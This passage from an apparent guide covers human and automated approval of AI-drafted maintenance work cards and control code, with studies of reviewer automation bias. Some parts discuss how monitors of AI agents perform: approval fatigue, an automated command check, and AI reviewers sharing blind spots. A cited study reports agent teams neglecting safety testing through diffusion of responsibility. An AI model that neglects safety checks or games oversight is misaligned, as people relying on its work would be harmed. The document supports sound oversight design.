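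| Setting | Who approves | Is a second person required? | Where a generated draft enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing, US | The quality control unit | Yes, for master production records: one person prepares and another checks | Before the quality unit's decision |
| Aircraft maintenance, EU | Whoever the organisation's exposition names | Not by the rule on modified instructions; critical tasks need an error-capturing method when staff do the work | At work-card preparation, or in the modification procedure if the method changes |
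| Process plants, US | Whoever the employer's change procedure names | Not by paragraph (l) | As part of the proposed change, before authorisation |
| Nuclear plants, US | Authorised personnel; changes return to the original approvers | Yes, for checking designs | Before the review for adequacy |

None of these rules exempts a document because software wrote it. They leave most organisations free to decide how approval works, and a badly designed approval process can meet the rules without protecting anyone.

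### Approving each answer or a reusable instruction

An approval gate can require a person to review every answer the assistant gives, or to approve an instruction once so that technicians can reuse the approved copy.

Approving every answer soon takes more time than a workshop has. If technicians request 60 instructions a day and a specialist spends ten minutes comparing each with the manual, the comparisons take ten hours. If the specialist instead spends two hours reviewing one work card that technicians use for 40 jobs, the review averages three minutes per job, although the specialist spends twelve times as long on the card as on a single instruction.

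Another advantage of reusable cards is that technicians read the same stored text each time, without querying the model again. A model's answers vary, so approving one answer is no evidence that the next will be correct.

However, a mistake in a reusable card reaches all 40 jobs. The card also becomes outdated when the manual changes, so software has to tie the approval to a specific manual revision and a list of aircraft or machines. This effort is worthwhile for routine tasks. For an unusual fault that may never recur, it makes more sense to approve the single answer, and the approval should cover only that job.

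A search result that opens the approved page needs neither kind of approval, because nobody has written a new instruction.

### Choosing the approver

The technician who asked for an instruction can approve it fastest. Technicians can see the machine, so they notice when a bracket blocks the wrench or the pump is a different model from the one on the card. But they may not know why the manufacturer specified a particular sequence, and they usually want to get on with the job. Their approval is enough for choosing among listed fault-finding checks.

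A specialist, such as a technical services engineer or a controls engineer, should approve new work cards and ordinary control code. The specialist can judge whether a changed step still achieves its purpose, but the technician may not have the documents needed to determine this.

An independent second person should also check draft instructions where an undetected error could injure someone. In a traditional two-person check, one person works out the text and another examines it. When an AI assistant generates the draft, it is less obvious who the first person is. If a planner asks for a procedure, skims it and sends it to an engineer for signature, the assistant counts as the preparer and the engineer as the checker, but only one person has read the procedure closely.

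US drug regulations (eCFR) list a few operations, such as calculating yields, for which automated equipment can replace one of the two people otherwise required. Preparing a master production record is not on the list, so one person must prepare and sign the record and a second must independently check and sign it. Other industries would do well to adopt the same rule for hazardous instructions drafted by AI. Whoever requests the draft is responsible for it as its preparer, must be able to explain every step, and cannot be the independent checker. A second AI model can look for errors before the check, but its approval should not count as a signature.

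Software can enforce much of the approval process. It needs a list of who may approve each type of document, and it should reject an approval from the person who prepared the draft. A small workshop with only one qualified engineer on duty can ask an engineer at another site to approve the draft, as long as that person can see the same documents and has time to read them. If no such person is available, the technician can still work from the manufacturer's procedure.

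### Nights and emergencies

A technician on a night shift may need an instruction when nobody is present to approve it. The organisation should decide in advance how to handle such cases, because a supervisor who has to make up a rule while the production line is stopped is likely to choose a lenient one.

Operators should never have to wait for a new approval to make a machine safe. They need emergency procedures for shutting down and isolating equipment that have been approved before any fault occurs. The assistant may open those procedures, but it should not write replacements. Once the machine is safe, most repairs can wait for the on-call approver or until morning.

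If a repair cannot wait, a temporary approval is a reasonable compromise. One nuclear plant used a form for temporary procedure changes, an old copy of which is held by the NRC. On it, staff record whether the change alters the intent of the procedure or raises an unreviewed safety question. If it does either, they may not issue the change without approval from the plant's review committee or superintendent. Otherwise, a shift supervisor and a member of management sign it. A temporary change expires after 45 to 60 days, and the form has a place for later review.

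The question about intent also works well for generated drafts. Correcting a wrong page reference doesn't change the intent, but replacing a pressure test with a visual check does, even if the assistant's output describes the two as equivalent. The people who sign should answer this question themselves, because a model's assessment of whether its own proposed change is minor is unreliable.

Nuclear rules also let staff depart from a condition of the plant's licence when a real emergency requires it. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that at least a licensed senior operator must still approve the action, though this person may rank lower than the usual approver.

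This suggests three settings for an assistant's approval gate. An unanswered request should expire and count as refused, however urgent it was. An emergency approval should cover one job and expire at the end of the shift. The software should send every emergency approval to the usual approver the next day, with the draft and the reason it was urgent. If a workshop uses the emergency route every week, it needs more approvers or more ready-made instructions.

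### When an edit voids the approval

An approved instruction is only as good as the match between the text that someone approved and the text that the technician reads. Software can check this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The gate can combine the fingerprint with the other conditions:

release = (f = f₀) ∧ (r = r₀) ∧ (a ∈ Q) ∧ (a ≠ p) ∧ (t < e)

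Here f is the fingerprint of the file about to be released, and f₀ is the fingerprint of the approved file. The current source revision is r, and the approver used revision r₀. The approver is a, the preparer is p, and Q is the set of people authorised for this type of document. The last condition compares the current time, t, with the approval's expiry time, e. If any condition fails, the instruction stays locked.

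Under the strict rule, a planner who corrects "vlave" to "valve" voids the approval of a 20-page procedure. If reapproval takes two days, staff will leave errors in place or correct printed copies by pen, and the official text will gradually stop matching what people do. One alternative is to exempt minor edits, but someone then has to decide which edits are minor, and even deleting "not" or moving a decimal point can change an instruction's meaning.

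A better solution is to void the approval after every edit and make the second approval quick. The software shows the approver only the differences between the approved file and the new one, so a corrected spelling takes seconds to accept. A change to a value, a warning or the order of steps should require another full comparison with the source. The appendix that CustomsMobile reproduces supports sending these changes back to the original approvers, who are more likely to know why the text was written that way.

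If an approver edits a draft, someone else has to approve the change. An engineer who rewrites step 6 during review becomes one of the draft's authors, and no one else has checked the new version of that step.

An approval can also lapse when the file has not changed. The manufacturer may issue a new revision, or a mechanic may modify the aircraft so that the card no longer applies to it. For control code, a new version of the vendor's compiler can produce a different program from the same text. In each case, the approver accepted something that was right at the time, so the gate has to check whether conditions have changed since the approval.

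### What the approver should see

If the approval screen shows only a draft and an "approve" button, the approver has to find the source, work out what differs and remember what might be missing. Software can do most of this, and it should use ordinary text comparison, because if the model that wrote the draft also lists its own changes, that list can contain the same mistake as the draft.

The source page should appear beside the draft, as an image of the actual page where possible, with each draft step lined up with the source step it came from. An empty space then marks any step that the draft has added or left out.

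The software needs to mark every changed value, including units, part numbers and tolerances. It should mark new values too, because a torque figure with no counterpart in the source has the least support. It should also mark small wording changes that reverse or weaken an instruction, such as "must" becoming "should".

Warnings need a separate list, because an approver cannot highlight text that is absent. The software can take the warnings attached to the source task and subtract the ones in the draft:

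missing warnings = W(source) − W(draft)

If the source has warnings about hydraulic pressure, hot surfaces and eye protection, but the draft omits the one about hydraulic pressure, the screen shows that warning in full. This works when the manual's files label their warnings. For a scanned manual, the preparer has to list the warnings by hand, and the screen should show that a person made the list.

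The approver also needs to see any questions that the assistant or the preparer could not answer, such as which of two conflicting current documents gives the right value, or whether an aircraft has a certain modification. A fluent draft tends to hide these gaps because it presents only one possibility. The form should therefore have a field for open questions, and the approver should not approve the draft until a named person has answered each one and given the source.

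When a document has no earlier version, the approver needs a checklist from outside the draft. The checklist would include process validation in a drug factory and the five points in the management of change rule in a chemical plant.

### A filled-in approval record

The record below continues the invented example of the hydraulic pump whose mounting-bolt torque fell from 35 to 25 N·m in revision 12. The shop now needs a new work card, and the planner gave the assistant last year's card as a layout guide.

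| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Work card 118, refit hydraulic pump, draft 2 |
| Reason | The old card follows revision 11 |
| Applies to | Serial numbers 101 to 180, after modification B |
| Source | Maintenance manual, revision 12, pump installation task, complete |
| Prepared by | R. Okafor, planner, using the assistant; the record stores the model and prompt versions |
| Steps | 14 in source, 14 in draft. Draft 1 had 13 and lacked the final leak check |
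| Values | 6 compared, all match. Draft 1 gave 35 N·m for the mounting bolts; the source gives 25 N·m with lubricated threads |
| Warnings | 3 in source, 3 in draft. Draft 1 lacked "Release hydraulic pressure before disconnecting any line" |
| Open question | Does modification B change the seal? Yes. L. Brandt confirmed the new part number in the current parts catalogue |
| Does the card change the manual's method? | No. It copies the steps in their original order |
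| First decision | Returned for correction, 16 November 2026, 09:40, L. Brandt |
| Second decision | Approved, 16 November 2026, 14:15, L. Brandt, technical services engineer |
| Fingerprint of approved file | 7C1E 90AB |
| Approval ends | On any revision or bulletin that affects this task, or on 16 November 2027 |

The 35 N·m was a real value from the old card, and an approver who knew the aircraft well might even have remembered it as correct. The comparison with revision 12 showed that it was out of date.

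Brandt returned the first draft without correcting it, and Okafor made the changes, so Brandt could check work that someone else had done. The record includes the errors from the first draft as well as the corrected second draft, so the organisation can see what kinds of mistake the assistant makes on its manuals.

If the answer to the question about the manual's method had been yes, this record would not have been enough, and the card would also have had to go through the organisation's procedure for modified instructions.

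Two tests that Nichols proposes for medical device companies also apply to this record. The company should be able to trace a document from the AI's draft to the controlled version, with the signature of a named and qualified reviewer. It should also be able to show that no AI-assisted text could have reached the controlled version without review. The record is enough to pass the first test for one card. The company can pass the second only if the software blocks the printing and display of any card that has no valid approval.

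### Who signs AI-assisted code

Software companies have more experience than plants with AI-written code, but one widely reported sign-off rule is disputed. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, describes both the report, which cited an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, and Amazon's denial. In its own statement, Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false.

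Internal documents obtained by CNBC suggest some tightening of controls. According to Roytburg, Treadwell wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, which could mean a second signature, a slower release or an extra test. Amazon's cloud business confirmed mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a separate outage but, The Stack notes, did not specify who counts as a peer. The seniority rule therefore remains unconfirmed, and other companies should not copy it as Amazon's established practice.

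Amazon says none of the outages involved AI-written code, so a rule limited to such code would also have missed the retail outage in which an engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old wiki.

A more general weakness of rules based on where code came from is that they rely on people to declare it. An engineer may ask a chatbot for an idea and then type the program by hand. Code from agents is also becoming common. The Stack reports that the chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company, put the share of its code written by agents at about half in early 2026. A plant should base the number of signatures on what the program can do to the machine, regardless of who or what wrote it. If an assistant wrote the draft, the preparer should still record that, so the reviewer knows the preparer may not have thought through every line.

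Three signatures are enough for an ordinary PLC program. The engineer who requested the code signs as its preparer and must be able to explain how it works. A second controls engineer who knows the machine signs as reviewer. The person named in the plant's change procedure then signs to authorise loading. The reviewer's seniority matters less than it might in a software company, because a senior engineer from another site may not know that a pump's level switch sticks in cold weather.

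The reviewer needs test results that include what remains unknown. The following example is for the corrected pump program, which turns the pump off whenever the tank level is low.

| Question | Result | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the pump stop whenever the level input reads low? | Proved for every sequence of inputs | Confirm that the property matches the written requirement |
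| Does the pump start when it should? | Proved | Confirm the same |
| Does the pump restart by itself when the water returns? | No, it waits for someone to press Start; the requirement does not cover this | Ask the process engineer which behaviour is right |
| Does a broken sensor wire read as "low"? | Not tested, because it depends on the wiring | Require a test at the machine before release |
| Does the program run correctly on the spare controller? | Passed, with the same file fingerprint | Compare the fingerprint with the file under review |

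A summary such as "all tests passed" would be true of this program but would leave out both unresolved questions. The gate should keep the program locked until the process engineer answers the third question, and the authorisation to load it should require the wiring test to be passed before the pump goes back into service. If the process engineer wants an automatic restart, the code and its fingerprint change, and the reviewer starts again with new test results.

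## How well reviewers catch errors

Requiring someone to open and approve a draft does not ensure that they notice its mistakes. In experiments, people often miss mistakes in AI output, and how many they miss depends heavily on the task and on what they see first. None of the experiments described here tested aircraft mechanics or controls engineers at work, and the nearest evidence comes from quality inspection and code review. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, but did not measure whether people accepted individual recommendations.

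### Inspecting circuit boards and reviewing code

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with a red mark on each defect it had found. The robot marked the first 72 defects correctly but missed 5 of 24 in the last part of the task. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5 defects, while those working alone found 4.2.

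Both groups moved their viewing window over almost all of every board and said they had worked hard. The researchers suspect that the people checking after the robot looked in the right places but paid less attention. If so, a log showing that an engineer scrolled through every page of a draft is weak evidence that the engineer checked it. The participants were students with nothing at stake, and comparing a work card with a manual takes more understanding than spotting a scratch. But the situation resembles working with a good assistant, which is right dozens of times before it makes a mistake.

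An AI's earlier comments also strongly influenced professional programmers. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers reviewed the code from scratch, while others started from a review written by ChatGPT. Both groups found a median of 50 percent of the planted faults. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed 42 percent of the faults on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. They kept 89 percent of its comments and mostly looked at the lines it mentioned. One serious fault ChatGPT missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16, a mistake similar to a wrong scaling factor in a PLC program.

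A third group started from a review that listed every planted fault, and their final reviews usually included all of them. A current model would list more faults than the 2024 version of ChatGPT did, so reviewers who start from its list would probably do better, though they would still tend to miss any faults it left out.

The AI in that experiment reviewed code, but when AI writes the code, people can miss problems that the task didn't mention. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers worked with AI coding assistants. Only two participants caught security problems of this kind. One saw immediately that any user could change anyone else's profile, and the other asked the AI whether there were further concerns. Fourteen sessions are too few to give a detection rate, but controls engineers also have to notice what a task leaves out, such as when a requirement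 doesn't say what should happen if a sensor wire breaks.

### Doctors and faulty AI advice

Medicine provides the closest parallel to approving a generated work card. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors or harmful omissions. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Nine in ten participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

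These experts were reading fluent text about their own field, as an engineer does when approving a work card. The main difference is that the engineer can compare the card line by line with an approved procedure, which should make many errors easier to find.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The review cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice because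 the system was simulated.

Other experiments found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 percent) and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone would be higher. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The rate of switching to a wrong AI answer was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

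In both of these experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the physicians editing patient messages had only the AI's draft to start from. Answering first plausibly explains part of the gap, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Several of the experiments that did find this bias used paid online workers, who have little reason to check carefully. Engineers reviewing cards for machines they know may do better than the worst figures here, although the physicians' results show that subject expertise doesn't guarantee this.

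Checking can also work very well. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A probable reason is that these reviewers knew, or could find out, exactly what the note should contain.

### Repeated permission requests

Agents that ask permission for each action create a different problem: people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of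 them. The approval rate alone can't show how many bad ones get through.

In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

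The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own machine is at risk. Anthropic was also justifying its decision to replace manual approval with this automated check. But neither fact easily explains the decline within a session, and people who click through approval requests for repair orders or parts reservations could easily develop the same habit.

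Many users also turn off approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run practically any command without asking. A plant can prevent this by not offering such a setting, but users will then have to answer every request.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of these rejections must occur because users prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they catch. It does suggest that people read a whole plan more critically than one command in a long series. A maintenance planner could therefore approve a complete set of work-order changes together and decide separately only on any that staff could not undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

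### What a second reviewer adds

The number of faults that escape review depends on how many drafts are faulty and on how well each reviewer works:

escaped faults = F × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)

F is the number of faulty drafts, d₁ is the share the first reviewer catches, and d₂ is the share of the rest that the second reviewer catches. With only one reviewer, d₂ is zero. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from a real workshop.

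| Situation | Faulty drafts | Missed by first reviewer | Caught by second reviewer | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts, one reviewer who catches 75% | 40 | 10 | No second reviewer | 10 |
| The same, with a fully independent second reviewer | 40 | 10 | 75% of the 10 | 2 or 3 |
| The same, with a second reviewer who shares some blind spots | 40 | 10 | 40% of the 10 | 6 |
| 3,000 drafts, one reviewer whose detection rate has fallen to 60% | 120 | 48 | No second reviewer | 48 |

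In the last case, 30 faults would have escaped even if the reviewer had still caught 75 percent. The other 18 escape because the checking is weaker. If a single reviewer of the first 1,000 drafts did only as well as the physicians who edited patient messages, about 27 of the 40 faults would get through.

A second reviewer's check may not be independent of the first, because the faults that survive a first check tend to be harder to catch. Anthropic's experiment provides a rough test. The automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only 6 of those, or about 5 percent. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have rejected about 16.

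People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets, either alone or one after the other in pairs. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, both searched for longer than people working alone. When the second person could see the marks, they searched for significantly less time than the first, although the two did not differ in the number of targets they found. Pairs did better than individuals in both experiments.

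Cymek also reviews earlier research with less reassuring results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who saw the ratings of a highly reliable colleague did much less checking themselves and found fewer quality defects. In another experiment, pairs who monitored an automated plant at the same time cross-checked no more of its decisions in total than one person alone. Two studies of autopilot monitoring found that pairs detected no more failures than individuals.

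These results favour having the second engineer check a hazardous work card separately. Software can hide the first reviewer's comments and verdict until the second has recorded a decision, then show both sets of findings to whoever resolves the differences. In the experiment on images, separate checks produced more detections but also more false alarms, so the organisation should allow time to resolve them.

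### Comparing the remedies

The best-supported remedy is for reviewers to work from the source before they see the draft. For a work card, the reviewer would open the manual task, write down the number of steps, the critical values and the warnings, and only then compare these notes with the card. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code, where the AI's review would follow the person's own.

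Two experiments on other tasks support this approach. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted 77 percent of the right ones but also 61 percent of the wrong ones. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of over-reliance, but when the AI was right, their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than the other group's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a better compromise for fact-checking. Showing people the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An assistant that opens the correct manual page before showing its draft would work similarly.

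*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start a hazard analysis from an AI's list will put most of their effort, an estimated 60 to 70 percent, into verifying the list and too little into looking for hazards it omits. Siddique proposes that engineers write their own list first and then ask the AI for gaps. The argument is theoretical and the percentage is not a measurement, but the argument agrees with what Tufano and colleagues saw when developers started from an AI's review.

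*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether staff still notice them, but does not test this in a trial. Airport X-ray systems already do something similar, inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Planted errors would let a workshop measure its own detection rate, which is otherwise very hard to find out. The workshop would need a fair number of them, because catching 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 50 to 90 percent.

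The planted errors should be realistic. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) added bugs to AI-written code for students, mostly small changes such as a different number or operator. Similar errors on a work card would be a torque of 35 N·m instead of 25 N·m, or a missing warning about hydraulic pressure. Software must keep any card with a planted error locked, even if the reviewer approves it, so that it can never reach a technician.

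The falling detection rate in Anthropic's experiment gives some direct support for limiting review volume. However, approving a command differs from spending ten minutes comparing a work card with a manual, and nobody seems to have measured how many cards an engineer can check properly in a day. An organisation could start with a cautious limit and raise it only if detection of planted errors stays steady. Reducing time pressure may also help. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure made the errors from accepting wrong advice larger, although experts did not accept wrong advice more often.

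*For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI drafts because the reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. Checklists address this weakness, but the evidence that they solve it is weaker. The closest experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), tested several prompts that make people question an AI-generated plan, and some of the differences in over-reliance between them were not statistically significant. The list of missing warnings on the approval screen will probably work better than a general reminder to look for omissions.

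Rotating reviewers has the least support. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who reviewed code from scratch commented on quite different lines from one another, so a new reviewer may notice something that the usual one overlooks, but may not know the machine. Having an outside engineer recheck a sample of approved cards would make more sense than rotating all reviewers on a schedule.

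If approving a card takes one click and returning it requires a form, the form should be removed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The approval screen should also leave out the preparer's job title. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), the stated seniority of a program's author biased reviewers' ratings, but a label saying that the author had used AI did not. Labelling a draft as AI-written is still useful for records, but it may not make reviewers examine the draft more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-generated but gave it no more scrutiny.

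### AI as an additional reviewer

An AI reviewer does not tire after 50 drafts, and it can be very good on short programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested AI reviewers on a corrected set of programming exercises. The reviewers wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9 percent when they also explained the fault and fixed it. When they rightly rejected a program, 93.1 percent of their fixes passed the tests. Farrag expects 9.2 working fixes for 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, which implies that the reviewers caught almost every faulty program.

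These exercises are far simpler than plant programs, and each states fully what the code should do. An AI reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but acknowledges that a model may fail to flag the kinds of flaws its own model family tends to produce. It adds that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, whereas a model may approve the code without comment. The paper proposes using several different models and requiring them to agree.

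More agents do not necessarily mean more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but the researchers made it impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did.

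The researchers attributed most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours explained about 84 percent of the average gap across the models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it.

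Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the gap varied widely. It was about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task and only 3 points for Mythos Preview on a second task, a news recommender. The teams were also choosing between conflicting goals, which is different from overlooking a wrong torque value. Still, the results are a reason not to divide a work card among five AI reviewers and treat their agreement as five independent checks. One reviewer should receive the complete card, the complete source task and a written list of what must never happen.

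The AI reviewer should give its findings after the person has recorded a decision, so that its list does not steer the person's attention. The card goes back for another look if the AI finds something the person missed. People should not shorten their own check because the AI found nothing.

### The comparison with present practice

People also write faulty instructions without AI, and reviewers miss many of the faults. The developers who reviewed code from scratch missed half of the planted errors. Many technicians skip the manual, and manuals contain errors too. It would be unreasonable to reject an assistant because reviewers miss a quarter of its mistakes if they also miss a quarter of the planners' mistakes, or if the alternative is a technician working from memory.

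This is a good argument, so an organisation should measure its current error rate before it introduces an assistant. Suppose 4 percent of cards written by planners are faulty and reviewers catch 75 percent of those, so that 1 percent of all cards reach the workshop with a fault. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of faulty AI drafts, the assistant can match that result only if no more than 2.5 percent of its drafts are faulty. An assistant that makes fewer errors than the planners could therefore still send more faulty cards to the workshop if reviewers check its drafts less carefully.

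The effect of extra output on safety also depends on what the new cards cover. If an assistant triples the number of cards and the new ones cover jobs that technicians used to do from memory, the work as a whole may become safer even if more faulty cards reach the workshop. If the new cards only split existing jobs into smaller documents, there is no such benefit to offset the extra faults.

Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's testers did, so requiring a person to approve every small action could make an agent less safe than using a good automated check. The check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It would not verify whether 35 N·m is the right torque for a particular pump, so a person with the manual open is still the better reviewer for that.

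### Losing the skill to check

A planner who edits drafts all year gets less practice at writing a procedure from the manual, and may gradually lose the knowledge needed to notice a missing step. New staff may never acquire it. This is plausible, but none of the experiments above followed the same people for months, so they cannot show how quickly it happens or how serious it is.

An organisation can measure how the assistant affects people's skills by testing the same people without it, once before introducing it and then perhaps every six months. In each test they would find a procedure, write a short work card from the manual and look for errors in a card written by a person. The organisation should record their mistakes and the time they take. The tasks need to be equally difficult each time but not identical. A comparable group that doesn't use the assistant would help to separate its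 effect from other changes. New staff should be compared with earlier trainees at the same stage.

These tests also help distinguish lost skill from over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as trusting AI advice when one would have made a better decision alone. If an engineer misses a planted error in an AI draft but finds a similar one in a card written by a colleague, the engineer still has the skill and the review process needs to change. If the engineer now misses both but used to find them, the problem is more likely lost skill. In that case the engineer needs practice, such as writing some of each month's cards without the assistant.

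## Testing before release and monitoring in use

Reviewers miss some errors, so an organisation needs to know how many the assistant makes. To measure this, it needs a test set, which is a fixed list of questions, each with a response that a qualified person has confirmed is correct. A demonstration won't show this, because the person giving it usually knows which questions the assistant handles well. The organisation also has to keep checking after release, because the manuals, the model and the questions all change.

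### Building the test set

The best test questions are ones that technicians have already asked. The organisation can find them in old manual viewer searches, calls to the technical services desk and shift handover notes, often with the original spelling. A random sample of these questions covers each subject roughly as often as it comes up in real work. The organisation should then add deliberately hard questions and score them separately, because their failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in daily use.

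The examples below are invented and continue the case of the pump whose bolt torque depends on the aircraft.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Real question | "Torque for pump mounting bolts, aircraft 142?" | 25 N·m with lubricated threads, beside the revision 12 page |
| Shorthand and misspelling | "hyd pmp mtg blt tq 142" | The same |
| Wrong-effectivity trap | The same question for aircraft 190, which has different bolts | The page for aircraft 190 |
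| Missing aircraft | "Pump bolt torque?" | A request for the registration |
| No approved answer | "How far can I bend the pump bracket back?" | A refusal, with the name of the engineer who can decide |
| Request for a verdict | "The crack is 4 mm. Can it wait?" | The published limit, without a verdict |

An effectivity trap works only if the collection contains the plausible but wrong page. To test questions with no approved answer, a tester can also remove a procedure from a test copy of the collection and then ask for it.

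In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on ship manuals from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, using both vague wording and missing procedures. They chose 25 faults, asked about each in four ways, and read the answers from the best of three small models.

| How they asked | All steps given | Some steps given | Wrong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
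| Manual's own terms, document named | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| Vaguer terms, document named | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Manual's own terms, no document named | 44% | 20% | 36% |
| Vaguer terms, no document named | 24% | 20% | 56% |

A tester who knows the manual well would ask questions like those in the first row and conclude that the assistant is wrong 8 percent of the time. A new technician might get a wrong procedure more than half the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the comparison shows how much a test result depends on who writes the questions.

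When the researchers removed the right procedure or emptied the collection, 52 to 72 percent of the answers were wrong. Some of the remaining answers contained the right steps, which the model had worked out from similar procedures or its training. Rossi and colleagues see this ability as promising for faults that no manual covers, provided experts validate the answers. Where staff must work from approved data, the test should count such an answer as a failure even if it is right, because the technician can't tell it from a wrong one. The assistant can still offer the similar procedures, labelled as written for other equipment.

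Testers should also weight each failure by the harm it could cause. For example, a failure that wastes time might count 1 point, one that could damage equipment 10, and one that could injure someone 100. In 300 tests, an assistant that gives 20 wrong part names would get 20 points, while one that fails only once, by leaving out a warning about hydraulic pressure, would get 100. The second assistant is more dangerous, even though it is right 99.7 percent of the time and the first is right 93.3 percent of the time. Because the weights are a matter of judgement, the organisation should add a simpler rule that any failure that could injure someone blocks release until someone has found and corrected the cause.

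Severe failures may be concentrated in a few questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), all 34 models tested gave a wrong answer to the highest-risk medical question, and 33 made an error classed as high-risk. If the same is true of maintenance questions, changing the model may not prevent the worst failures. Any question that has produced a dangerous answer should stay in the test set permanently.

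### What model-written questions can show

Collecting real questions takes time, so researchers often have a language model write test questions instead. Claude wrote questions for Ha and colleagues that covered four parts of the Cessna manual equally, which a small sample of real questions would not do. Experts checked the questions and revised any that no technician would ask, and the researchers found several typing errors. Questions like these are good for finding chapters that the search handles badly.

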